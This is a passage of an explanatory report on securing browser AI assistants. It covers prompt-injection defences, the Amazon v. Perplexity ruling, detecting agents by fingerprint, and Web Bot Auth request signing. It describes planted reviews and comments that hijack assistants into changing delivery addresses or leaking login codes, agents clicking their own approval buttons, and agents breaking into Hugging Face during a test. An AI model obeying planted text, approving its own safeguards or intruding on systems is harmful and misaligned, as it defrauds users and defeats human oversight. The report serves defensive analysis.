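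INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, such as the prices of two jackets. The language model that made the plans also evaluated them, and it judged 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate for the task, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's. Iqbal did not carry out any of the plans, so the difference in completed tasks is unknown.

INTACT assumes the website is honest and treats whatever the site's own server delivers as the site's content. A shop's server usually delivers customer reviews too, so INTACT would not ask the user before acting on a link inside a review, although the review's text still couldn't direct an action on anything else. Attacks that span several pages are outside its scope.

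The table compares how the three designs would handle the planted review. The entries are inferences from the published designs, not test results.

| What the review asks for | Chrome | ceLLMate | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the mailbox during a shopping task | Probably blocked by the relevance check | Blocked | Blocked, unless the review contains a link to the mailbox |
| Change the saved delivery address | Depends on the critic | Blocked if the sitemap lists address changes | Blocked |
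| Post a login code when the task includes the mailbox | Depends on the critic and the user | Blocked unless the task allows public posts | Blocked, but the assistant can't copy a real discount code either |
| Choose a more expensive jacket | May pass until the user pays | Passes unless a price limit applies | Blocked in a review, possible in the jacket's own listing |

### An assistant without logins

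The simplest way to separate the assistant's powers from the user's is to give the assistant a browser profile in which the user isn't logged in anywhere. Each profile keeps its own cookies, so if a planted review sends the assistant to the user's mailbox, the mail service displays its login page. This works even if the attacker controls the model completely, and it doesn't require a critic or a sitemap. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas, and Trail of Bits recommends a separate browser for the assistant's tools.

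A logged-out assistant can compare prices and often fill a basket, but it can't check an order, use a saved address or read a travel confirmation. Berschadski promotes Chrome's assistant with the example of an agent that logs in to several billing sites, collects the invoices and reconciles them. Such products are commercially appealing partly because they can access users' accounts, which a logged-out mode prevents.

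Separate cookies leave some risks. If the user logs in to the shop in the separate profile, a hijacked assistant could change the delivery address there. An assistant on the user's machine still uses the user's network, so in an office it may reach company pages that require no login from that network. It may also have access to private data through its memory or connectors, as Perplexity's assistant did in CometJacking. A fake login page can deceive a user who takes over from the assistant to type a password.

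### What confirmation prompts can stop

Chrome, ceLLMate and INTACT all leave some decisions to the user. A confirmation prompt works best when it shows something the user can recognise as wrong, such as a purchase that nobody requested or a message containing a login code. But someone who asked for a jacket will probably approve a prompt to buy one, even if a planted review influenced the choice, because the harmful action looks like the task.

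A person also has to be the one who answers the prompt. Hossen's agents pressed the approval button themselves because it was on a web page. In Google's illustration of a purchase, the assistant's own window tells the user to take over and complete the payment. This request probably gets more attention than a yes-or-no question, because the user has to look at the payment page.

Research cited by Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that frequent approval prompts make people less careful. The published tests of ceLLMate and INTACT did not measure how people answered, and Google has not released approval rates for Chrome. Iqbal found that INTACT would never interrupt the user on 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks. On 58 of the other 112, it would ask about a dialog for cookies or similar consent, which many people already dismiss without reading.

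If attacks are rare, users could learn to approve requests automatically even at this low rate. If one task in 1,000 met an attack like those in Iqbal's tests, then in a million tasks INTACT would request approval for an action in roughly 103,000 harmless tasks and 128 attacked ones. Users would see about 800 harmless requests for every hostile one.

Asking the user to approve every action with an outside effect would be far worse. Nearly half of the 3,466 steps in INTACT's plans for the harmless tasks could send a request or have another effect that the user can't undo. Asking about each of these steps would produce about one and a half prompts per task. Anthropic has moved toward fewer prompts by letting a classifier approve many actions in its extension, but this makes the classifier's mistakes more serious.

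CeLLMate asks the user once, before the assistant opens any page, so an attacker can't time the question or influence its wording. But the user has to approve a general power, such as writing comments, without knowing what the assistant will write. Chrome asks before the assistant sends a message, when it can show the actual text and recipient. A browser could combine the two by setting a general limit at the start and asking again only before a payment or a message.

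## Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of whose request it is

When the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser orders something on Amazon, the request comes from the user's browser and uses the user's login. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether such requests count as the user's or Perplexity's. The dispute concerns assistants that do what their users ask. The same question arises when an assistant is hijacked, but then the request could also count as the attacker's.

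### Amazon's allegations

Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal district court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law, the CDAFA. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts through Comet. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, but that Perplexity then broke the agreement and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

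The alleged disguise was the user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. That wording is slightly misleading, because browsers normally send such a string anyway, and Amazon wanted a different one whenever the assistant was active. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, so one would expect it to send a Chrome-like string. Comet is not unusual in this, since Claude for Chrome also gave the local browser's version in tests by Fayolle and colleagues.

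Even if Amazon is right, this differs from impersonation by outside software because the browser, login and cookies are the customer's own. The user-agent string conceals only that a model is choosing the clicks.

Amazon also alleges that Perplexity evaded a technical block. According to getcommit.dev, a software vendor's blog, Amazon said in court filings that it blocked Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity restored access with an update within 24 hours. The case has not reached trial. Amazon also claimed in the lawsuit that Perplexity's system posed security risks, and by then Brave had published its Reddit attack on Comet.

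### Perplexity's answer and its supporters

Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet off Amazon because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Its legal argument was that the assistant acts for the user. In its opening brief on appeal, Perplexity said an agent sent to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity also argued that the assistant is software with no intent of its own, so any intent to enter an account is the user's.

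Amazon replied that the assistant works autonomously, like "an efficient human shopper", and that Perplexity's servers direct it. Bristows' *Agentic AI* sets out both positions. Both are partly accurate, since the user chooses the goal and Perplexity's model determines the steps to reach it.

Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their views. The digital-rights group EFF argued in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. EFF is more broadly concerned about large companies using the CFAA against developers whose tools give people new ways to use a website. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the AI research group EleutherAI also supported the brief.

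*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed together, also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. Jake Karr, the institute's lawyer, later said that computer-crime laws should not penalise tools that automate users' access to their own information. He was also concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms. One can accept these arguments about how far a criminal law should reach without believing that Comet is safe.

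### The path between Comet and Amazon

When a user asks Comet to find coffee filters on Amazon, the assistant sends Perplexity screenshots of the pages and receives instructions, such as to click a particular product. The user's browser makes all the requests to Amazon.

In its brief, Perplexity adds that the assistant may instead send a snapshot of the page's HTML, and that the company encrypts the captures and deletes the screenshots within 30 days. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". The companies therefore agreed on how the requests reached Amazon but disagreed about what that meant legally.

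### The injunction and the stay

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), her main reason was that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity to enter customers' accounts, whatever the customers had permitted. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that she still considered the question close.

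The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company had acted on Facebook with users' consent. Under that case, a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if the platform's users consented to that access.

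The ban was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The suspension, which SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) described as provisional at first, remained in place during the appeal.

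At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Another judge, John Hinderaker, said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

### The decision of 4 August 2026

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers.

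The court first considered whether Perplexity communicates directly with Amazon's servers. It concluded that Perplexity does not, relying on EFF's description of the system, which it said "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

The court then considered whether Perplexity uses the assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the court did not consider that alone to be entry into Amazon's computers.

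It distinguished *Power Ventures* because that decision mostly concerned authorisation and assumed access. It also recognised that Comet's assistant does more than the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users.

The possible consequences for users also influenced the decision. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, customers who used Comet might be criminally liable for helping, and the court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that. Because the CFAA carries criminal penalties, the court interpreted any ambiguity against liability.

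The California law defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer. The court still concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon or causing the access, so Amazon's second claim failed for the same reason.

Bristows sees a difficulty in this reasoning because the court attributed the assistant's actions wholly to the user, even though the assistant could not shop without Perplexity's instructions. Calling the assistant a tool does not resolve this, because a tool can have more than one operator.

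The path the data takes does not settle whose request it is either. An intruder who shops through the browser on someone else's computer also sends nothing directly to the shop, but few people would say that the computer's owner had entered the shop's system. A Comet user, unlike that owner, has asked for the shopping, so the ruling is most convincing when the assistant is doing what the user wanted.

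#### The evidence of security risk

The court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court considered the evidence of cyber-risk limited and thought users would blame a worse shopping experience on the assistant they had chosen. On the public interest, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

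This judgement concerned the evidence of harm to Amazon and does not establish that Comet is safe. The published attacks on Comet mostly show harm to users through their email or accounts. A retailer would need evidence that such attacks also cause it losses, such as refunds for orders the customer never wanted.

Bristows wonders whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened after the hearing, might have changed the court's view. The comparison is loose, because those agents broke into a company during a test of their abilities, whereas Amazon's risk is that a stranger steers a customer's assistant inside an account the assistant can already use.

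#### What the court left open

The court limited its holding to access under the CFAA, as applied to this assistant's interactions with Amazon on the evidence before it. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

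Those terms may be more useful against customers than against Perplexity. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon addresses its rules on agents to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to the companies that make agents. Contracts can still be effective against a company that has accepted them. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

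The ruling may also not extend to cloud browsers such as ChatGPT Agent's, even when the user makes the same request as a Comet user. Ropes & Gray expects that the result could be different when a vendor's system contacts a website directly. If so, the legal position of the same purchase would depend on where the browser runs.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how vendors help their users. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose customers used its software to buy scarce tickets. In Goldman's reading, the customers operated the software, but RMG helped by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A vendor that gives enough help of this kind might become the legally relevant actor.

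Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in saying that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The decision concerns only a preliminary injunction under two statutes and one design of assistant.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to FindLaw. In its petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that this left the August ruling in place. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon can present more evidence.

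### When planted text causes the request

Judging by the court's reasoning and the limits it stated, the ruling probably doesn't settle who accesses a site when planted text, rather than the user, causes the request.

Suppose a user asks Comet to summarise a forum discussion, and a comment there makes the assistant open Amazon and change the user's delivery address. The data takes the same path as before, and Perplexity's servers still never contact Amazon, so Perplexity's position on the court's first point is unchanged.

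In Amazon v. Perplexity, the court treated the user as the person accessing Amazon because the assistant was carrying out the user's task there. Here, however, the user asked only for a summary of another site and may not know that the assistant opened Amazon. The CFAA requires intentional access, which would be hard to attribute to this user.

The attacker did intend the access, but the attacker's computer never contacted Amazon either. If a court looked only at who connected to the server, it might find that nobody had intentionally accessed it. A more plausible test is whether the attacker used the assistant as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit asked about Perplexity. The California law may fit this case better, because it also covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes someone else's computer to be accessed.

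Perplexity could still face a claim that it built an assistant too easy to manipulate, since the court left tort claims open. The user, though a victim of the attack, might also have breached Amazon's terms by using the assistant, because those terms apply to anyone who allows an agent to operate.

Proving what happened would be difficult in any of these disputes. Amazon's logs would show an address change from the customer's browser. The screenshots and instructions that passed through Perplexity might show that the assistant had been reading a forum just before the change, and perhaps include the planted comment. But if Perplexity deletes the screenshots within 30 days, they could be gone before the customer notices a missing parcel.

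### Recognising an assistant by its browser or behaviour

If an assistant does not identify itself, a website has to infer its presence from other evidence. *FP-Agent*, published in May 2026 by Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis (not the group that designed SOPGuard), tested how well this works. The researchers built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and write in a forum. Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern each completed 1,000 runs across the three tasks, and 56 students supplied 546 human runs for comparison.

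A script on the site collected each visitor's browser fingerprint (technical details such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone) and behavioural fingerprint (how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse). The researchers trained classifiers to identify which of the seven assistants had made a run, or whether a human had. They used 80% of the runs for training and the rest for testing.

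The researchers also trained classifiers on two tasks and tested them on the third to see whether the results held on unfamiliar pages. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Trained on all three tasks | Tested on an unseen forum | Tested on unseen flight booking | Tested on an unseen shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
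| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Browser fingerprints did poorly because they mostly reflected the computer. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use had identical fingerprints on the same Mac, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. None shared a fingerprint with a student, but the students had used their own computers. On a real shopping site, an assistant in a customer's everyday browser would probably share the customer's fingerprint.

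Comet had a distinctive fingerprint because of small differences in how it reported fonts. Amazon could perhaps use this fingerprint to recognise Comet, but it would be the same whether the assistant or the user was clicking, so blocking it would also turn away customers who shop by hand in Comet.

Behaviour gives better evidence of who is clicking. The students moved the mouse continuously across the page, while the assistants' pointers appeared directly where they clicked. Comet and Atlas pasted whole pieces of text, and Claude for Chrome usually filled in a field in one step. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus produced individual keystrokes, but these averaged less than 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly.

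#### What the scores leave uncertain

The behavioural F1 scores fell sharply on unseen tasks. The drop could matter less to a shop than it seems, because the score also falls when the classifier mistakes one assistant for another, and a shop may only need to know whether a person is present. The F1 score alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from confusing assistants with people.

The combined scores fell less, but they are probably higher than they would be in real use. The researchers ran the local assistants on a few lab machines, so the classifier could recognise those machines again in a new task. It could not rely on this with millions of customers' computers.

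Even a perfect test score leaves room for false alarms. The test set contained about 109 human runs, a fifth of the total. If *p* is the true share of human visits that the classifier would wrongly flag, the chance of seeing no error in 109 independent runs is

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁹*

The chance of a perfect result is still 5% when the false-alarm rate *p* is about 2.7%, so the true rate could be that high. At that rate, a million human visits would produce about 27,000 false alarms. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent. Each student contributed several, and all the students were undergraduates at one university.

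Other people may behave more like software. A password manager fills in fields at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard may not move a mouse. A shop that blocked visitors on this evidence could exclude some disabled customers.

Wang and colleagues designed the classifier to recognise only the seven assistants they studied, and they warn that behaviour may change as products develop. The combined classifier took about a minute to reach its best performance, and the behavioural one about three minutes, so a hijacked assistant might submit an address form before then. The shop could still check the new address before sending a parcel, but it couldn't recall a message the assistant had already posted.

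#### Cloudflare's result

The researchers also put their website behind Cloudflare's free bot protection and turned on its controls for blocking AI bots. Of the seven assistants, only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Manus identifies itself and Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot, which is probably how Cloudflare recognised it.

Cloudflare blocked some requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the vendors' servers. Claude for Chrome and Comet continued to work in the local browser. A site owner who saw only the log of blocked requests could wrongly conclude that Cloudflare had stopped both assistants.

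FP-Agent detected all seven assistants, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had trained it on those same assistants. They also did not test Cloudflare's paid products. The result mainly shows that protection based on names does little against an assistant that uses its user's browser and does not identify itself.

### Recognising an assistant is not recognising an attack

Even perfect detection of assistants would not show Amazon whether an attacker had taken control of one. FP-Agent classifies assistants regardless of intent, and the experiment included no hijacked ones. Cryptographic signatures would not show whether an assistant had been hijacked either.

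Blocking all assistants, as Amazon wants to do with Comet's, would also stop the hijacked ones, but customers who want help with their shopping would lose it. More narrowly, the shop could let assistants browse and fill a basket, and ask the customer before accepting a new delivery address from an assistant.

The shop would have to ask somewhere the assistant can't answer, so a button on the page or an emailed code would not be enough. A prompt in the shop's app on the customer's phone would be safer, as long as it shows the new address and the assistant can't control the phone.

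## Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

A shop that wants customers to confirm any new address an assistant submits has to know which requests come from assistants. It also has to watch for impersonation, because other software can gain by pretending to be a trusted assistant if shops give that assistant easier access.

The User-Agent header does not help against this, because any program can copy another's user-agent string. Google-Agent, for example, is the name that agents on Google's servers use when they browse for a user. PPC Land's *Google-Agent joins the crawler list as AI browsing gets an official identity* gives its mobile user-agent string, which looks like that of Chrome on an Android phone with the agent's name and a link to Google's documentation added. Scrapers already impersonate Googlebot, Google's search crawler, this way, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing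 Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

Websites can also check a request's network address against a list that the operator publishes. This works fairly well for a company that owns its addresses. But as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, many operators rent machines from a cloud platform, and the address then identifies the platform more clearly than the operator. The check is useless for an assistant on a home computer, which shares its address with the other devices in the household.

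Web Bot Auth is a protocol that replaces these clues with a cryptographic signature. Its main specification is a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google.

### How the software signs a request

The operator of an assistant creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which can only check them. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed place on its own domain.

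For each request, the software chooses which parts to protect and signs them by the rules of HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard also known as RFC 9421. The standard lets the sender sign only some parts because proxies on the way to the website may change others. If *B* is the text made from the chosen parts and *k* is the private key, the signature is

*s = Sign(k, B)*

The server builds the same text from the request it received, *B′*, and uses the public key *K* to check that

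*Verify(K, B′, s) = true*

If anyone has changed a signed part, *B′* differs from *B* and the check fails.

An assistant might send the following request to change a delivery address. The long values are shortened, and the Signature-Input line is split to fit.

```
POST /account/address HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:9fKq...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
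Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="Hq3v...";nonce="7TzM...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB2x...:
```

The first line submits a form to the shop's address page, and the Host line identifies the shop. Content-Digest holds a hash of the form, a short value that changes if the form does. Signature-Agent gives the location of the operator's keys. Signature-Input lists the signed parts and the conditions of use, and the last line is the signature.

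| Part | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `@method` | POST | Using the signature for another type of request, such as DELETE |
| `@authority` | The shop's host name | Using it on another website |
| `@path` | The address page | Using it elsewhere in the shop |
| `content-digest` | Hash of the form | Replacing the delivery address |
| `signature-agent` | The operator's domain | Presenting it under another operator's name |
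| `created` and `expires` | Noon UTC on 1 December 2026, and one minute later | Using it after that minute |
| `keyid` | Hash of the public key | Nothing by itself, but it tells the server which key to use |
| `nonce` | A random value for this request | Using it twice, if the server remembers the value |
| `tag` | Web Bot Auth | Passing off a signature made for another purpose |

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

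Someone who obtains a copy of a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption hides the request from most of the network, but a proxy or a badly protected log could still expose it. In the example, a replay could only repeat the same address change within the same minute.

The protocol requires far less protection than this. An operator may sign only the website's host name, the Signature-Agent value, the times, the key identifier and the tag. Until it expired, a signature from a harmless page view would then also be valid on a request to change the user's address. The attacker would still need the user's session cookie to make the change, but anyone who copied the whole request would have that too. Meunier and Major made the hash of the form optional because most automated traffic only retrieves pages, but leaving it out would be a mistake for an assistant that submits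 forms.

The draft doesn't require a nonce either. A nonce works only if the server remembers every value it has seen until the signature expires. If a server receives *λ* signed requests per second and each signature lasts *T* seconds, it must remember about

*λ · T*

values. At 1,000 requests per second, that is 60,000 values for signatures that last a minute and 86.4 million for signatures that last 24 hours, the longest lifetime Meunier and Major recommend. Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and suggests an expiry of about a minute instead, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*.

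A stolen private key is worse than a copied request because the thief can sign any request. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but it has no way to notify every website. A site that has saved a copy of the directory will accept the thief's signatures until it fetches a new copy. The sample directory in the draft allows sites to keep their copy for a day.

A website can also attribute a request to the wrong sender if it looks up saved keys only by key identifier. Suppose an impostor publishes a key on its own domain and sends the shop a properly signed request, so the shop saves the key. The impostor then signs a second request with that key but names the assistant's domain. The shop finds the saved key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the assistant. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up a key together with the address it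 came from.

### An unfinished standard already in use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, set April 2026 as the date for sending the authentication method to the IETF's steering group for review. The working group didn't adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September 2026, and the draft still has to go through that review. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

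Some of the delay may come from disagreement about what the protocol is for. At a meeting in Montréal, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem and the use cases before it took up the documents (IETF, 2025). Campbell also suggested that mutual TLS, in which the sender proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection, would take less work. But many websites sit behind a proxy such as Cloudflare's, and the sender's connection ends there, while a signature inside the request can pass through the proxy to the website.

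Some companies began signing requests before the standard was finished. Rijo's overview from September 2026 lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, among the software that signs its requests. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent. A month later, Meta began signing a small share of requests from its Muse assistant, according to a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome quoted in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Meta had not announced the change.

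| Company | Role | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | ChatGPT agent's requests |
| Amazon | Signs | AgentCore's browser traffic, with one key for the service and separate customer keys planned |
| Google | Signs | Some Google-Agent requests, as an experiment |
| Meta | Signs | A small share of requests from Muse and a search crawler |
| Cloudflare | Verifies | Across its network, once an operator has registered its key directory |
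| Akamai | Verifies | For its customers, who choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request |

Amazon has an interest as both an agent operator and a website owner. It signs requests from its own agents, and it is suing Perplexity over an assistant that Amazon says hid its identity.

An operator must sign all its requests to fully protect its name from impostors. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* tells websites to keep checking network addresses because many genuine requests are still unsigned. A website therefore can't reject a request that claims to come from Google-Agent just because it has no signature.

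Google also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly can answer a request before checking the signature and penalise the sender later if the check fails. That is reasonable for a request to read a news article but not for one to change a delivery address, because a parcel might be sent before anyone reverses the change.

### Assistants in the user's own browser

The four signing services in the table run on their operators' machines. Google limits its test to agents on its own infrastructure, which excludes Gemini in Chrome when it clicks and types in the user's browser. No vendor appears to have announced signed requests for assistants that run in the user's own browser, and websites find these assistants the hardest to identify.

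A private key is much harder to protect on users' machines than on a few well-guarded company servers. If a company put the same key into every copy of a browser, somebody would extract it, and any program could then sign requests as the assistant. The company would have to replace the key, and signatures from every copy that had not been updated would stop being valid.

Each device could have its own key, held in a security chip that doesn't release it. Extracting one key would then compromise only one device. But a browser with ten million users would need ten million public keys, and Meunier and Major advise servers to refuse directories with too many keys. Each key would also permanently identify one person's device, so websites could use it to track that person from site to site.

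Alternatively, the browser could send the details of each request to the vendor, whose server would sign them with a single key and return the signature. The private key would never leave the vendor's servers. However, this would delay every request and give the vendor a record of what the user does on each site. The vendor would also need to be sure that it was signing for its own browser. An impostor with an account might copy the browser's messages to get signatures, although the vendor could limit how many each account received.

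The browser must also distinguish the assistant's requests from the user's. If it signs both, shops that restrict assistants will turn away people too, as they would by blocking Comet's fingerprint. The browser would have to record whether the user or the assistant made the click that led to each request, including requests that the page's scripts send several seconds later.

### A valid signature on an attacker's request

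Suppose these problems are solved, or the user has logged in to the shop in a cloud browser that signs its requests. The user asks the assistant to compare two rain jackets. A planted review leads the assistant to open the account page and enter the attacker's address. The browser submits the form and signs the request shown in the example above.

The shop then checks it:

1. The request names the assistant's operator, and the shop has a recent copy of the operator's key directory.
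2. The directory contains the key that the request identifies.
3. The request arrived four seconds after noon, before the signature expired.
4. The shop has not seen the nonce before.
5. The hash matches the form, and the signature matches the method, host name, path and other signed parts.

The shop correctly concludes that the operator's software sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. The session cookie and the anti-CSRF token are also valid. The signature protected the attacker's address from alteration along with the rest of the signed content.

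The signing software signs whatever the browser sends, including requests caused by prompt injection. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. The working group's charter excludes user authentication and a vocabulary for what bots intend to do.

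A sender may add and sign a line describing the purpose of a request, but this would help little in a hijacked session. If the model writes the description, the attacker can influence it. If the software copies the user's original words instead, the shop has to judge whether an address change fits a request to compare jackets.

The shop can still use the signature to recognise that an assistant submitted the address, and hold the change until the customer confirms it. If the browser adds the signature outside the model's control, the planted review can't make the assistant leave it out. Signing can therefore support a defence against hijacked requests, although a signature doesn't show whether a request was hijacked. It doesn't help against forged commands, which deceive the assistant before it sends anything to a website.

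#### One operator, many users

A shop also can't tell from a shared key's signature which of the operator's users is behind a request. Cloudflare illustrated the problem on 5 November 2026 with a personal assistant named Ezra who runs errands for four clients. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes how a store can't prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, and how a bank that catches one client guessing passwords can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

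Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity want to add information about users and their reputations. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a Hashed User ID would let a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. This should help against a user who abuses an assistant, but in the rain jacket example the identifier would point to the victim. A shop that treated it as proof of responsibility could ban the customer whose parcel the attacker had stolen.

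### Evidence that the user agreed

To show that the user wanted the new address, the shop needs evidence that the assistant can't produce. A passkey could provide that evidence. A passkey is a private key that the user's device or password manager holds for one website. It normally signs only after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

Logging in with a passkey isn't enough, because the session stays open and a hijacked assistant can use it for hours. The shop would need a fresh approval for the particular change. It could save the change as pending and combine its details, *t*, with a new random value, *n*:

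*c = H(n, t)*

*H* is a hash function, so a different address gives a different *c*. The user's device signs *c*. The shop then checks the signature and carries out only the pending change. If the assistant later submits another address, the old approval doesn't match it.

This proves that someone unlocked the passkey for that change, but not that they knew what the change was. A browser's ordinary passkey prompt names the website but doesn't show a delivery address, so a hijacked assistant could trigger the approval when the user expects to log in. The shop should therefore ask for the passkey in its phone app, where it can show the full address. The method also fails if the assistant can unlock the passkey itself, for example through a password manager that the user has left unlocked and that doesn't ask again.

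Standards for this kind of approval are at an early stage. The IETF (2026) agenda for a July meeting on OAuth, which lets users give one service access to another, lists talks on a "Transaction Authorization Challenge" and on gaps in agent authorisation.

#### Signed mandates

Approving each step defeats the purpose of an assistant that shops while the user is asleep. For such tasks the user could sign a mandate in advance, a statement of what the assistant may do. The assistant would attach it to the order, and the shop or the payment company would compare the two. A mandate for one blue rain jacket under £80 might allow an order *o* only if it is for such a jacket and

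*price(o) < 80, address(o) = saved address, time(o) ≤ expiry and earlier orders = 0*

These conditions resemble ceLLMate's policies, but the shop can check them without trusting the user's browser. An order for a £200 jacket or one sent to the attacker's address would fail the check, but an order for a poor £79 jacket from a dishonest seller would pass. The mandate would also give the shop evidence in a dispute, which Ezra's store didn't have.

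The user must sign before the assistant reads any hostile text, or at least see the terms somewhere the assistant doesn't control. Otherwise a planted review could influence the draft, and the user might sign an attacker's conditions along with their own.

Payment companies have a strong reason to build such systems, because they often decide who bears the cost of a disputed order. Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that PayPal, Google and Amazon have launched protocols for purchases by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth, according to Rijo. But in many of the attacks on browser assistants, the attacker wanted an email or a login code, and nobody paid for anything. Payment companies don't check Reddit comments, so Reddit or the browser would have to ask for approval there.

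### Voluntary signing, large operators and privacy

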